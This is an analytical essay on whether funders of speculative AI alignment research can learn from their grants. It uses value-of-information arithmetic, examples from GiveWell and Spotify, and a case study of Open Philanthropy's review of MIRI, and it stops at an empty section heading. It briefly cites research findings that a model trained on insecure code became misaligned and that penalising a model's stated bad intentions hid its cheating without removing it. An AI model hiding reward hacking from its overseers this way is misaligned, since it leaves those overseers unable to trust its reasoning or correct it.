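# Slow and ambiguous feedback: how much funders learn from speculative alignment grants

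## Speculative alignment grants and why their results are hard to judge

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Some researchers experiment on existing models, looking for deception or cheating and trying to train it away. Other work is mathematical or consists of arguments about systems nobody has built. AI companies employ many of these researchers. Foundations, private donors and governments fund much of the remaining work through grants to universities, small nonprofits and individuals.

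Many alignment grants are speculative, meaning they pay for research that will probably fail but could matter a great deal if it succeeds. Funders learn from such a grant only if somebody can tell whether the research succeeded, and can tell in time to affect the next grant. Neither is assured in alignment research, though funders often defend speculative grants by saying they will learn something whatever happens.

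### Who pays, and for what

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose figures are often best guesses, counts 184 grants from Coefficient Giving's AI fund in 2025. It puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, at around $30–40 million across a hundred grants in recent years. Governments now contribute too. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year under the Alignment Project, an international coalition that the UK AI Security Institute leads.

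Speculative grants are smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributed donors' money from 2017 until it closed in 2026, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is about $42,000 a grant. Its successor typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, and rarely more than $300,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Longterm Wiki, which keeps an unchecked copy of the old fund's records, lists a six-month salary of $13,000 for translating safety texts into Russian, and $40,000 for one person to work on alignment and long-term strategy while moving into the field. Larger grants do not always run much longer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which is policy work rather than alignment research,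 offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

A funder deciding whether to renew such a grant therefore has a few months of results to judge, or a year or two at best. It may also have little time to study them. The *Funder Bulletin* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time staff add up to roughly one full-time employee, for 100 to 200 grants a year. That is one or two working days per grant, including the time spent on applications the fund turned down.

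### Hits-based giving and its two claims

The usual case for this kind of giving comes from *Hits-based giving* (2016), which Holden Karnofsky wrote when he led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths; the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths in expectation, and he treated them as equally promising. He argued that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant. The Rockefeller Foundation's spending on agricultural research is widely credited with setting off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was by one historian's account the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size would make up for many failures, so Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, without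 strong evidence for it or the agreement of most experts.

This claim is about the total value of a funder's grants, and it holds even if the funder never evaluates them. Suppose a fund makes a hundred grants of $50,000, of which ninety-nine achieve nothing and one does good that the fund would gladly have paid $20 million for. The fund spent its $5 million well even if nobody ever identifies the successful grant. Peter Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to check the claim by counting hits, and offered $1,500 to whoever would carry it out.

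The claim that failures teach the funder something is separate, and more has to happen for it to be true. Somebody has to recognise the failures as failures, work out what they have in common, and give differently afterwards. Karnofsky's essay says little about this. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the essay, is more explicit. It describes grant investigators forecasting the odds that a grant will succeed and tracking those forecasts over time, and says "That feedback helps us steadily improve our judgment". The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund similarly argues to donors that a fund which sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes will know the field better than an individual can.

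Speculative grants sometimes do teach funders what to fund next. Coefficient Giving recounts that it began funding campaigners for looser housing rules when nobody knew whether reform was possible, then gave them more after the early activists proved more credible and influential than expected. The example comes from a list of successes that the funder picked itself, but it shows how an early result can guide later grants. Good campaigns produce signs like these and bad ones mostly do not, so the funder had a reason to give more. Funding something partly because the result could change later decisions is exploration, and the expected improvement in those decisions is the value of the information. A risky grant that changes no later decision adds only variance, meaning a wider spread of outcomes.

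The two claims are also somewhat in tension. A funder who gave a project a 5% chance of success already expected it to fail, and will learn little when it does. The funder would learn much more from a success, but successes are rare by design, and in alignment the funder might not recognise one.

### Why success is hard to see

Much alignment research is meant for AI systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can test a method for supervising superhuman systems on today's models, but it might work on those and fail on a superhuman one. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that the field differs less from others than people suppose, but it still acknowledges that safety research may be harder to verify than research on making AI more capable, partly because nobody can safely test the techniques on a superintelligence.

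Funders also cannot count on learning from the most informative failures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) compares flawed capabilities research with a flawed safety case, the argument that a system is safe to build or deploy. Engineers can try again when flawed capabilities research makes a training run fail, but after acting on a flawed safety case they may get no second try, or get one only after serious harm. Decisive evidence that an alignment method fails might therefore arrive with the disaster the method was supposed to prevent, when there are no later grants to improve. The absence of disaster is only weak evidence that a method works, since the system might have behaved well without it.

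That leaves expert opinion, and the experts disagree about what the problem is. In Carlsmith's experience, some people regard theoretical work on alignment as basically the only kind that matters, and others regard it as basically irrelevant, so a project's rating will depend heavily on who judges it. Hits-based giving makes this worse in one respect. Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy would sometimes want to make a grant that many of its staff's friends strongly supported but that interested few people outside their circle. He accepted this chiefly because a ban on such grants would exclude some of the best ideas, and he listed safeguards, such as disclosing the connections and seeking out counterarguments. But if the people who judge the results come from the circle that recommended the grant, the funder learns less from their approval than from a stranger's.

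Finally, useful results can go unrecorded. An engineer at an AI company may read a paper and change a training procedure without ever citing it, and a researcher may drop a bad plan after a private conversation. The Transformative AI Fund intends to leave some grants out of its public database because the work requires privacy, and will report them only in aggregate. Credit for small early grants is also hard to assign. The fund says in its announcement that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. If so, the grant deserves a large share of the credit for what the organisation later achieves, but only if no one else would have paid. The funder never observes the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant.

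### Late verdicts and unreliable ones

These difficulties are of two kinds, delay and ambiguity, which call for different remedies. A verdict here means any judgement, from any source, that a project succeeded or failed. Delay means that the verdict comes late. Ambiguity means that verdicts are wrong too often for the funder to rely on them, because worthless research is judged a success (a false positive) or valuable research is judged a failure (a false negative).

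A funder who backed AI safety via debate in 2018 had to wait years for experimental evidence about it. That year, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers are known, by assigning one system the true answer and the other a false one and checking whether a judge who starts out ignorant ends up with the truth. In 2018 no language model could argue well enough for the test to mean much, so Carlsmith classes the proposal, along with other early schemes for using AI to help supervise AI, as work that people could at first assess only by thinking about it. Within about five years researchers were running experiments of this kind.

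Attempts to define agency mathematically give funders ambiguous feedback. Several groups have tried to define formally what makes a system an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals, because many arguments about dangerous AI depend on that idea. A referee can check the proofs in such a paper within weeks, but the proofs don't establish whether the definition captures the property that would make a future system dangerous. Competent referees can disagree about that now and still disagree in ten years, so a funder can get a quick opinion on this question but has little reason to trust it.

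Malaria work can also face long delays. Coefficient Giving has funded research on gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through wild mosquito populations, and reports that the money advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. If gene drives work, health authorities will be able to compare malaria cases and deaths before and after the altered mosquitoes are released, and in places with and without them. Working out how much of a fall is due to the mosquitoes takes some care, but few people dispute what counts as a case of malaria. Alignment has no agreed measure like this. A funder can cope with delay by waiting, or by spacing its grants so that evidence from the early ones arrives before it commits to the later ones. Waiting alone doesn't resolve ambiguity, so the funder also needs a better test or better judges.

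### Experiment, proof and thinking about it

How clearly funders can judge a grant's results depends a good deal on what they can use to check the work. Carlsmith asked whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, and concluded that much depends on whether people can tell good research from bad, which grantmakers also have to do.

Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. Some work can be judged by a clear metric, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. More often, researchers have to interpret experiments. In one of his examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other teams can repeat an experiment like that, vary it, and test rival explanations. Formal methods play a similar role in mathematics, where a reader can check each step of a proof.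 Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging research by experiment and proof, and points to steady progress and wide agreement in the sciences that rely on them.

Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research, meaning work that experiment and proof can do little to check at the time when someone has to judge it. His examples from alignment include early arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, analyses of how a trained system might acquire goals of its own, and overall strategies for safety. People can assess such work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith grants that this provides some signal, and that philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree on the answers. He still rates the human record here as weak, because disagreement in philosophy, futurism and politics is so widespread and lasts so long. The UK AI Security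 Institute has raised the same concern about research tasks that are hard to judge. Agreement that a paper is good is also only part of what a funder needs, because a careful, original paper can be about something that turns out not to matter.

One objection is that ordinary science also relies on conceptual thinking throughout and manages tolerably well. When two laboratories measure the same quantity by different methods and get different numbers, repeating both experiments may only confirm both numbers. Someone has to realise that one method rests on a false assumption and is measuring something else. If biologists can evaluate that kind of insight, the objection goes, alignment researchers should do no worse.

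Carlsmith already allows for most of this, because he classifies ideas by how people can check them, not by the kind of thinking that produced them. He does not count relativity as conceptual research, though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because astronomers could test its predictions. The biologist's suspicion about the faulty method is also testable. So the objection does not help defend work that nobody can yet test, but it does show that experiments, including alignment experiments, need interpreting too. Carlsmith cites one by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized a model during training for the bad intentions it expressed in its written reasoning. The training hid the cheating but did not remove it, so a funder who measured only openly stated bad intentions would have recorded a success.

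When people can't check a piece of work directly, they usually judge its source. Carlsmith separates evaluating the work from evaluating the process behind it. For example, a reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still ask about the professors' reputations and the peer review. Grantmakers constantly judge work this way. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records and reports, as one of its most consistent findings, that past performance predicts future results. Relying on track records is sensible in a field where work can be judged dependably, but if the earlier judgments rested on the opinion of a few like-minded experts, the track record rests on that opinion too. Coefficient Giving also says that it will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. This rule is less demanding than it sounds for conceptual work, because a grantee can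 clearly describe success, such as a correct account of agency, even if nobody can tell whether it has been achieved.

A project's place in this scheme can also change, as it did for debate once language models improved. A test helps the funder only if it becomes possible before the next decision. If experimenters can't test a theory until 2031, a funder deciding in 2027 whether to renew the grant has to rely on opinion.

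## A worked example: what a $200,000 grant can teach its funder

In this invented example, a funder has $10 million to spend later, either on a mixture of established research groups (the default) or on a new, untested alignment agenda. One unit is the good that $1 million does when spent on the default, so the default yields 10 units. The funder gives the agenda a 10% chance of being good, in which case the $10 million would yield 50 units. If the agenda is bad, the money yields nothing. The agenda is therefore worth 5 units on average, half as much as the default, and a funder who learned nothing more would choose the default.

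Before deciding, the funder can give $200,000 to a small team working on the agenda. That money would have done 0.2 units of good elsewhere. Leaving aside for now any good the team's research does directly, the grant is worthwhile only if what the funder learns improves the later decision by more than 0.2 units on average.

### What a verdict is worth

The method for valuing this information comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (reissued 2000). Before gathering evidence, the decision-maker lists the possible results, works out the best choice after each, and averages the expected payoffs of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result. The value of the information is that average minus the expected payoff of the best choice without the evidence.

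A perfect verdict would always show whether the agenda is good. Nine times in ten, the funder would learn that the agenda is bad, keep to the default and gain nothing. One time in ten, it would learn that the agenda is good, move the money and get 50 units instead of 10. The verdict is therefore worth 0.1 × (50 − 10) = 4 units, twenty times the cost of the grant.

Real verdicts come from people who make mistakes. Suppose that referees judge 70% of good agendas favourably, and 20% of bad ones. Among a hundred agendas like this one, ten would be good and ninety bad, with these results:

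| | Good agendas | Bad agendas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable verdict | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Unfavourable verdict | 3 | 72 | 75 |

Only 7 of the 25 favourable verdicts (28%) are correct, but an agenda with a 28% chance of being good still yields 14 units on average, 4 more than the default. The funder gets a favourable verdict a quarter of the time, so the referees are worth 1 unit on average. Perfect verdicts would be worth 4. Mistakes account for the difference, because backing bad agendas loses 1.8 units (18% × 10) and dropping good ones loses 1.2 (3% × 40).

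The same sum works for any referees. If p is the initial chance that the agenda is good, and the referees favour a share s of good agendas and a share f of bad ones, then moving the money after a favourable verdict gains, on average,

p × s × 40 − (1 − p) × f × 10

units. The 40 is what the funder gains by moving the money to a good agenda, and the 10 is what it loses by moving the money to a bad one. For the 70/20 referees this gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.

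All of this value comes from favourable verdicts. The funder was not planning to pursue the agenda anyway, so an unfavourable verdict, which it receives three times out of four, does not change its plans.

Failures are more useful when the funder would otherwise have kept paying. Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* describes such a case at GiveWell, which directs donations to global health and poverty programmes. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, which encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for seasonal jobs. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and a rise of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's bar. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have sent the programme $5 million a year. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?*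 counts disappointing results as useful because the money can go to something better.

The invented funder would be in the same position if it had started with a 30% chance that the agenda was good. The agenda would then be worth 15 units and would be the default. An unfavourable verdict from the same referees would cut the chance to 14%, and the funder would move the money back to the established groups. The verdict would be worth 2 units. So a funder can tell in advance whether it will learn anything from a failure by asking whether it would have funded the work on a larger scale without the test.

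GiveWell does this kind of calculation for real grants. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* that GiveWell directs about $10 million a year to new randomised trials and uses the value of information as one input in choosing them. In an example from Brown's slides, a $2 million study has a 30% chance of moving $10 million a year for ten years from programmes ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers to one that is eleven times as cost-effective as cash. The study is estimated to be twelve times as cost-effective as cash, slightly better than spending the $2 million on programmes directly. It costs 2% of the money at stake, the same proportion as the invented grant. The alignment funder, though, is buying an opinion rather than a trial that measures something like vaccination rates.

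### The point at which the verdict becomes worthless

Suppose instead that the referees are somewhat worse, favouring 60% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones. A favourable verdict still raises the chance that the agenda is good from 10% to 18%. But an 18% chance of 50 units is worth 9.1, less than the default, so the verdict is worth nothing to the funder, who places the money as it would have without the referees.

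The agenda's chance of being good has to rise from 10% to 20% to match the default, which means its odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A favourable verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the agenda is good than if it is bad. This ratio is 3.5 for the 70/20 referees and 2 for the 60/30 referees. The grant is exploration only if the ratio is above 2.25; otherwise it just adds variance, even if the funder finds the reports interesting.

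Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the approach, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above some threshold, and a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across that threshold. By the paper's formulas, the invented funder's 70/20 verdict is worth having only if the initial chance that the agenda is good lies between 6.7% and 40%. Below that range, the default remains the better choice even after a favourable verdict, and above it the funder would back the agenda whatever the referees thought.

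Tuberculosis tests discriminate much better than the invented referees. De Rooij and colleagues report that modern molecular tests detect 73–91% of the cases that a laboratory culture would find and wrongly flag 2–4% of the rest, which makes the likelihood ratio at least 18. Even with tests this good, doctors misjudge when to treat. Calculations put the treatment threshold for one form of pulmonary tuberculosis at a probability of 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. A funder who judges by feel whether the evidence is strong enough could easily be off by as much.

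The lower limit of 6.7% seems to count against the most speculative grants. A funder who gives the agenda a 5% chance gets nothing from the 70/20 verdict, because the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 4.75. But this holds only if the prize stays the same, and hits-based funders assume that long shots have larger prizes. If the agenda has a 1% chance of yielding 500 units, its average value is still 5 units, the required ratio falls slightly, to about 2, and the 70/20 verdict is worth 1.45 units. The funder would then have to put $10 million into an agenda that it still thought 97% likely to be worthless. The arithmetic supports doing so, but it depends heavily on the estimate of 500 units, which is the number the funder is least able to check.

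Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed more generally that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing, because it doesn't move anyone's beliefs enough to change a decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on the form of the information. If the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence that a given quantity of information allows, even a little is worth something.

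Suppose that, in the invented case, 2% of good agendas produce a sign that bad ones never do, such as a striking prediction that comes true. The funder will almost certainly not see this sign, but if it appears, the funder can move the money with confidence. The chance of seeing it is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.08 units. That is less than the grant costs but more than the 60/30 verdict is worth, even though the verdict shifts the funder's beliefs every time. A funder who wants to learn from small grants may do better to look for work that could produce a rare, decisive result than for work that will reliably earn a mildly encouraging review.

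### Waiting, and the grant's direct value

So far we have assumed that the verdict arrives immediately. Suppose instead that it takes years, and that each year the funder commits 15% of what remains of the $10 million to other projects. After five years, 44% is left. The gain is proportional to the money the funder can still move, so a 70/20 verdict that arrives then is worth 0.44 units instead of 1. At 9.9 years its value falls to 0.20 units, the cost of the grant, and the funder only breaks even.

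A perfect verdict would still be worth the price if it arrived after 18 years, but it would have to arrive within about eight and a half years to be worth as much as the 70/20 referees' opinion today. An early opinion of that quality is therefore worth more to a funder than a decisive experiment a decade later. If the only early opinion available is of the 60/30 kind, the experiment is worth more, because the delay removes only part of its value and the 60/30 opinion has none.

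The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* include a basic theorem that a decision-maker should always postpone a decision to see free evidence that might change it. Waiting isn't free here, because money goes out while the funder waits. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a dissertation from Ronald Howard's decision analysis programme at Stanford, is devoted to this kind of depreciation.

The 15% is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. GiveWell's model for its $3.8 million contribution to a study of free eyeglasses discounts future benefits at 4% a year. At that rate, the 1 unit would still be worth 0.68 after ten years. A funder in a field that changes quickly probably loses more, because the decision the grant was meant to inform may have passed. GiveWell also estimates a 60–80% chance that it would fund the eyeglasses programme without any study, which limits how much a good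 result could change. The funder in this example should make a similar deduction if it might have learned the verdict anyway, for instance because another donor was already supporting the team.

Counting the grant's direct value reduces what the funder gives up for the information. If the first $200,000 does as much good per dollar as the later $10 million would, it yields 1 unit when the agenda is good and nothing otherwise, or 0.1 units on average. The money would have yielded 0.2 units elsewhere, so the funder gives up 0.1 units for the information, and the grant is worthwhile if the 70/20 verdict arrives within about 14 years. If early money does twice as much good per dollar as later money, the grant does as much good on average as the money would have done elsewhere, even if the funder learns nothing from it. But a funder who defends the grant as a way of learning should be able to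 name the verdict it expects, roughly when it will arrive, and the later decision it could change.

### Trusting a verdict too much

A decision-maker who updates correctly never expects to lose by seeing more data. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023) prove this for their statistical model in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*. It holds more generally because such a person can always ignore evidence that is too weak to act on, but that requires knowing how weak the evidence is.

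Suppose the funder believes its referees have rates of 70% and 20%, when the true rates are 40% and 30%. It moves the money after every favourable verdict, as it should if it were right about the rates. The sum is now 0.1 × 0.4 × 40 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.6 − 2.7, a loss of 1.1 units. The funder would have done better to make no grant and hear no verdict. The loss is slightly larger than the 1 unit it would have gained if the referees had been as good as it believed.

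The funder is unlikely to notice that its assumed rates are wrong. Under those rates 25% of verdicts would be favourable, while under the true rates 31% would be. Over twenty grants, the funder would expect about five favourable verdicts and get about six. Only the eventual fate of the agendas can show which rates are right, and the funder cannot see that yet. Asking more referees does not help much if they tend to make the same mistakes, a problem that bears on Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

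A funder unsure of its referees can give even odds to the two possibilities. The average referee then favours 55% of good agendas and 25% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.2. This is just below the threshold, so the funder should ignore the verdict. In this example, a funder should act on its referees' verdict only if it thinks they are more likely than not to be good. Funders seldom estimate their referees' accuracy, though it matters as much as the agenda's promise.

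### Why wrong rejections last

The funder is more likely to correct the mistake of backing a bad agenda than that of dropping a good one. If researchers spend $10 million on a bad agenda, somebody will probably notice over the years that little has come of it. But when the funder drops a good agenda, the team disbands and produces no more evidence. With the 70/20 referees, this happens to 30% of good agendas.

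Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People and organisations that learn from experience repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If something looks worse at first than it is, they stop trying it and never learn their mistake. Denrell and March show that this kind of learning is biased against risky and new options, even when nobody dislikes risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an apparently inferior option less often but do not abandon it. That includes a funder who cuts an agenda's budget without closing it.

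The funder's records would make this worse. After a hundred decisions it would have backed 25 agendas, and if their true quality eventually became known, it would learn that 18 were bad. Its records would not show that 3 of the 75 agendas it dropped were good. The funder would naturally conclude that its referees were too lenient, but a stricter standard would lead it to drop more good agendas.

*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) analyses a related setting, in which each acceptance makes the decision-maker's information more precise and each rejection returns its precision to a baseline. Similarly, a funder that leaves an area may lose the staff and contacts who could have judged the next proposal in that area.

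A second review of the rejected agendas would not help in this example. Only 4% of the 75 dropped agendas are good, below the 6.7% at which the 70/20 verdict starts to be useful. If new, independent referees with the same accuracy judged one of them favourably, its chance of being good would rise to just under 13%, still short of the required 20%. The funder is therefore right not to seek a second opinion, even a free one, and the good agendas stay dropped. Better evidence would change this, as would evidence that someone else paid for, for example when another donor keeps a rejected team going.

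Denrell and March discuss a different protection, which is to adapt slowly or remember results less reliably. Organisations that do this are more likely to retry risky and new activities, but they also persist longer with activities that really are bad. For a grantmaker, this would mean renewing some grants after a disappointing report. If renewing a bad agenda loses 10 units and renewing a good one gains 40, this would be worthwhile if good and bad agendas were equally common. But here the rejections include 24 bad agendas for every good one, so renewing them would lose more than it gained on average.

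### Early signs

Funders rarely wait for a single final result. Within a year or two of a grant, they can see whether the team published, whether other researchers cite or use the work, and whether a method does well on a benchmark. Most of these early signs are weak evidence alone. Suppose that one such sign appears for 60% of good agendas and 40% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One sign doesn't change the funder's decision. Two together have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is exactly the threshold at which the funder is indifferent. Three have a ratio of about 3.4, which is enough for the funder to move its money.

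Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within both the good agendas and the bad ones, so that one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Early measures of research often aren't independent. A well-known author may attract citations, and the citations may attract a second grant, whatever the merit of the idea. If the third sign always accompanies the second, it adds no evidence and the funder is still at the threshold. A funder who multiplies anyway will be relying on evidence that is much weaker than it seems, which is the mistake of trusting 40/30 referees as though they were 70/20.

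Even three independent signs are worth just 0.29 units if the funder moves the money only when all three are favourable. It takes nine to match the single 70/20 verdict, and a funder is unlikely to find nine independent early measures of the same small project. Signs do come sooner than the verdict, though, and three independent ones after one year are worth 0.24 units, slightly more than the 70/20 verdict after ten years.

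### Progressive feedback

Early signs are sometimes good enough that a decision-maker hardly needs to wait. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case at Spotify, which wanted to recommend new podcasts that listeners would keep returning to for 60 days. If Spotify waited 60 days to find out, the shows would no longer be new, but relying on a quick proxy, such as whether people listened again the next day, could lead it to promote the wrong shows.

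Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees results only for the options chosen. In the version Zhang and colleagues study, the final reward comes late, but partial results arrive along the way and make it steadily easier to predict. They call this progressive feedback. Their algorithm starts with an estimate of how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total, and updates its forecast for every show as each day's data come in. It then tries shows in proportion to their chance of being the best.

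They measure the value of progressive feedback as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the reduction in uncertainty about a show's true long-term reward when the partial results are added to those that are already complete:

V = H(reward | complete results) − H(reward | complete and partial results)

where H stands for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the early results are unrelated to the reward, V is zero and the algorithm does no better than if it had waited. If they predict the reward perfectly, it performs as if there were no delay. Between these extremes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the algorithm's expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks by a factor of e^(−V), apart from a small rounding term. A value of 0.7 cuts the limit in half.

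Mutual information measures how much a funder learns from the early signs, not how much they improve a decision. By this measure, the 60/30 verdict contains nearly four times as much information as the sign that only 2% of good agendas produce, yet the verdict is worth nothing to the hypothetical funder and the rarer sign is worth 0.08 units. Spotify can use small improvements in its forecasts because it makes a vast number of recommendations and can adjust each one slightly. A funder making one large decision needs evidence strong enough to change it.

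In simulations using real Spotify listening data, the algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that saw the full 60 days at once, and the next-day proxy did badly. Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's recommendations used only completed 60-day records, so new shows received a default score. With progressive feedback, recommendations of recent shows led to over 50% more listening over the following 60 days, though Spotify recommended recent shows about equally often in both groups. Across all podcasts, people listened for over 10% longer per recommendation but tried slightly fewer new shows, so a company that tracked only first listens would have counted the change as a small failure. The tested version did not deliberately try out uncertain shows, so the gains came from using early signs well, and the test provides no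 evidence about the value of exploration.

The algorithm could use early listening to predict later listening because Spotify had many finished cases to learn from. Zhang and colleagues estimated the relation between the two from 200 earlier shows, each with thousands of listeners whose full 60 days were on record. When they replaced this estimate with an uninformative starting point, the algorithm did only about as well as waiting. In an earlier paper on the method, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) describe it as learning across past releases how to judge a new one quickly.

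An alignment funder has early signs of how its grants are doing, but few past grants whose real value is known. It can count a grantee's citations after two years, but to learn whether their likelihood ratio is 1, 1.5 or 3, it has to compare the citations of grants known to be good with those of grants known to be bad. Spotify had the added advantage of a final reward that was easy to observe, a count of the days on which people listened. Progressive feedback shortens the delay when the real outcome can eventually be observed. If the final judgment of a grant is a matter of opinion, the funder can at best learn to predict that opinion.

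A funder needs many cases to learn much when successes are rare. In the model that Fleischhacker and colleagues use, n observations provide a share n/(n + α) of the value of unlimited data, where α is the weight of the decision-maker's existing beliefs, measured in observations. Suppose the funder's guess about how often good agendas attract citations has the weight of ten observations. The funder then needs to observe ten good agendas to get half the value of unlimited data, which takes about a hundred grants with known results if one agenda in ten is good. The Long-Term Future Fund made many more grants than that, but they help only insofar as someone later established which ones had worked.

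## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent years on the mathematics of how an AI system smarter than people should reason and decide. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support through four grants between 2016 and 2020. Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy ran an unusually thorough review and published its doubts, which makes this a good case for studying how much a funder can learn from expert opinion about conceptual research.

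### The 2016 review

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, it turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on research it called agent foundations. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does. MIRI wanted a theory of good reasoning that avoided this assumption and also covered systems that reason about themselves. It thought nobody was likely to build very capable AI safely without such an understanding.

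Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to evaluate because it didn't fit into any academic field and few people had the background to judge it. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because their work would show what further hires might achieve. MIRI sent three finished papers, one draft and a result on "logical induction" that it had not yet written up. Four of the five were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the other was about theorem-proving software that reasons about systems like itself.

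Four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the four written papers among themselves, with two reading each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked these reviewers whether the arguments were sound, new, difficult and significant for the theory of reasoning. He asked the advisers how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like it would reduce the risk from AI. MIRI wanted the logical induction result kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

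The reviewers generally found the work competent but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the judgement about potential particularly tentative.

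### Why Open Philanthropy gave anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It could see a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one it thought would signal its attitude accurately.

Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI partly because it doubted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. If the other advisers were wrong, the research might be very valuable, and traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field and to keep the field's thinking diverse, since MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods. The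 research might also improve, because most of MIRI's researchers were recent hires and it had just announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning.

Other reasons for the grant concerned the past or had little to do with research. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and with helping other useful researchers and organisations get started. It shared many of MIRI's values, and MIRI could use the money immediately. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that, especially as it expected to ask for more of their time.

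A funder learns nothing from rewarding past work or paying for someone's time. Doubt about an assessment is a reason to explore only if another year of funding will help resolve it. Open Philanthropy expected it to, because MIRI would have more chances to make its case. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. It planned a deeper reassessment in two years, when it would look for a clearer argument for the research's relevance, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, "and/or new positive impact along some other dimension". The last criterion made the test easy to pass, since almost any active organisation can point to some new good it has done.

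### MIRI's advance prediction

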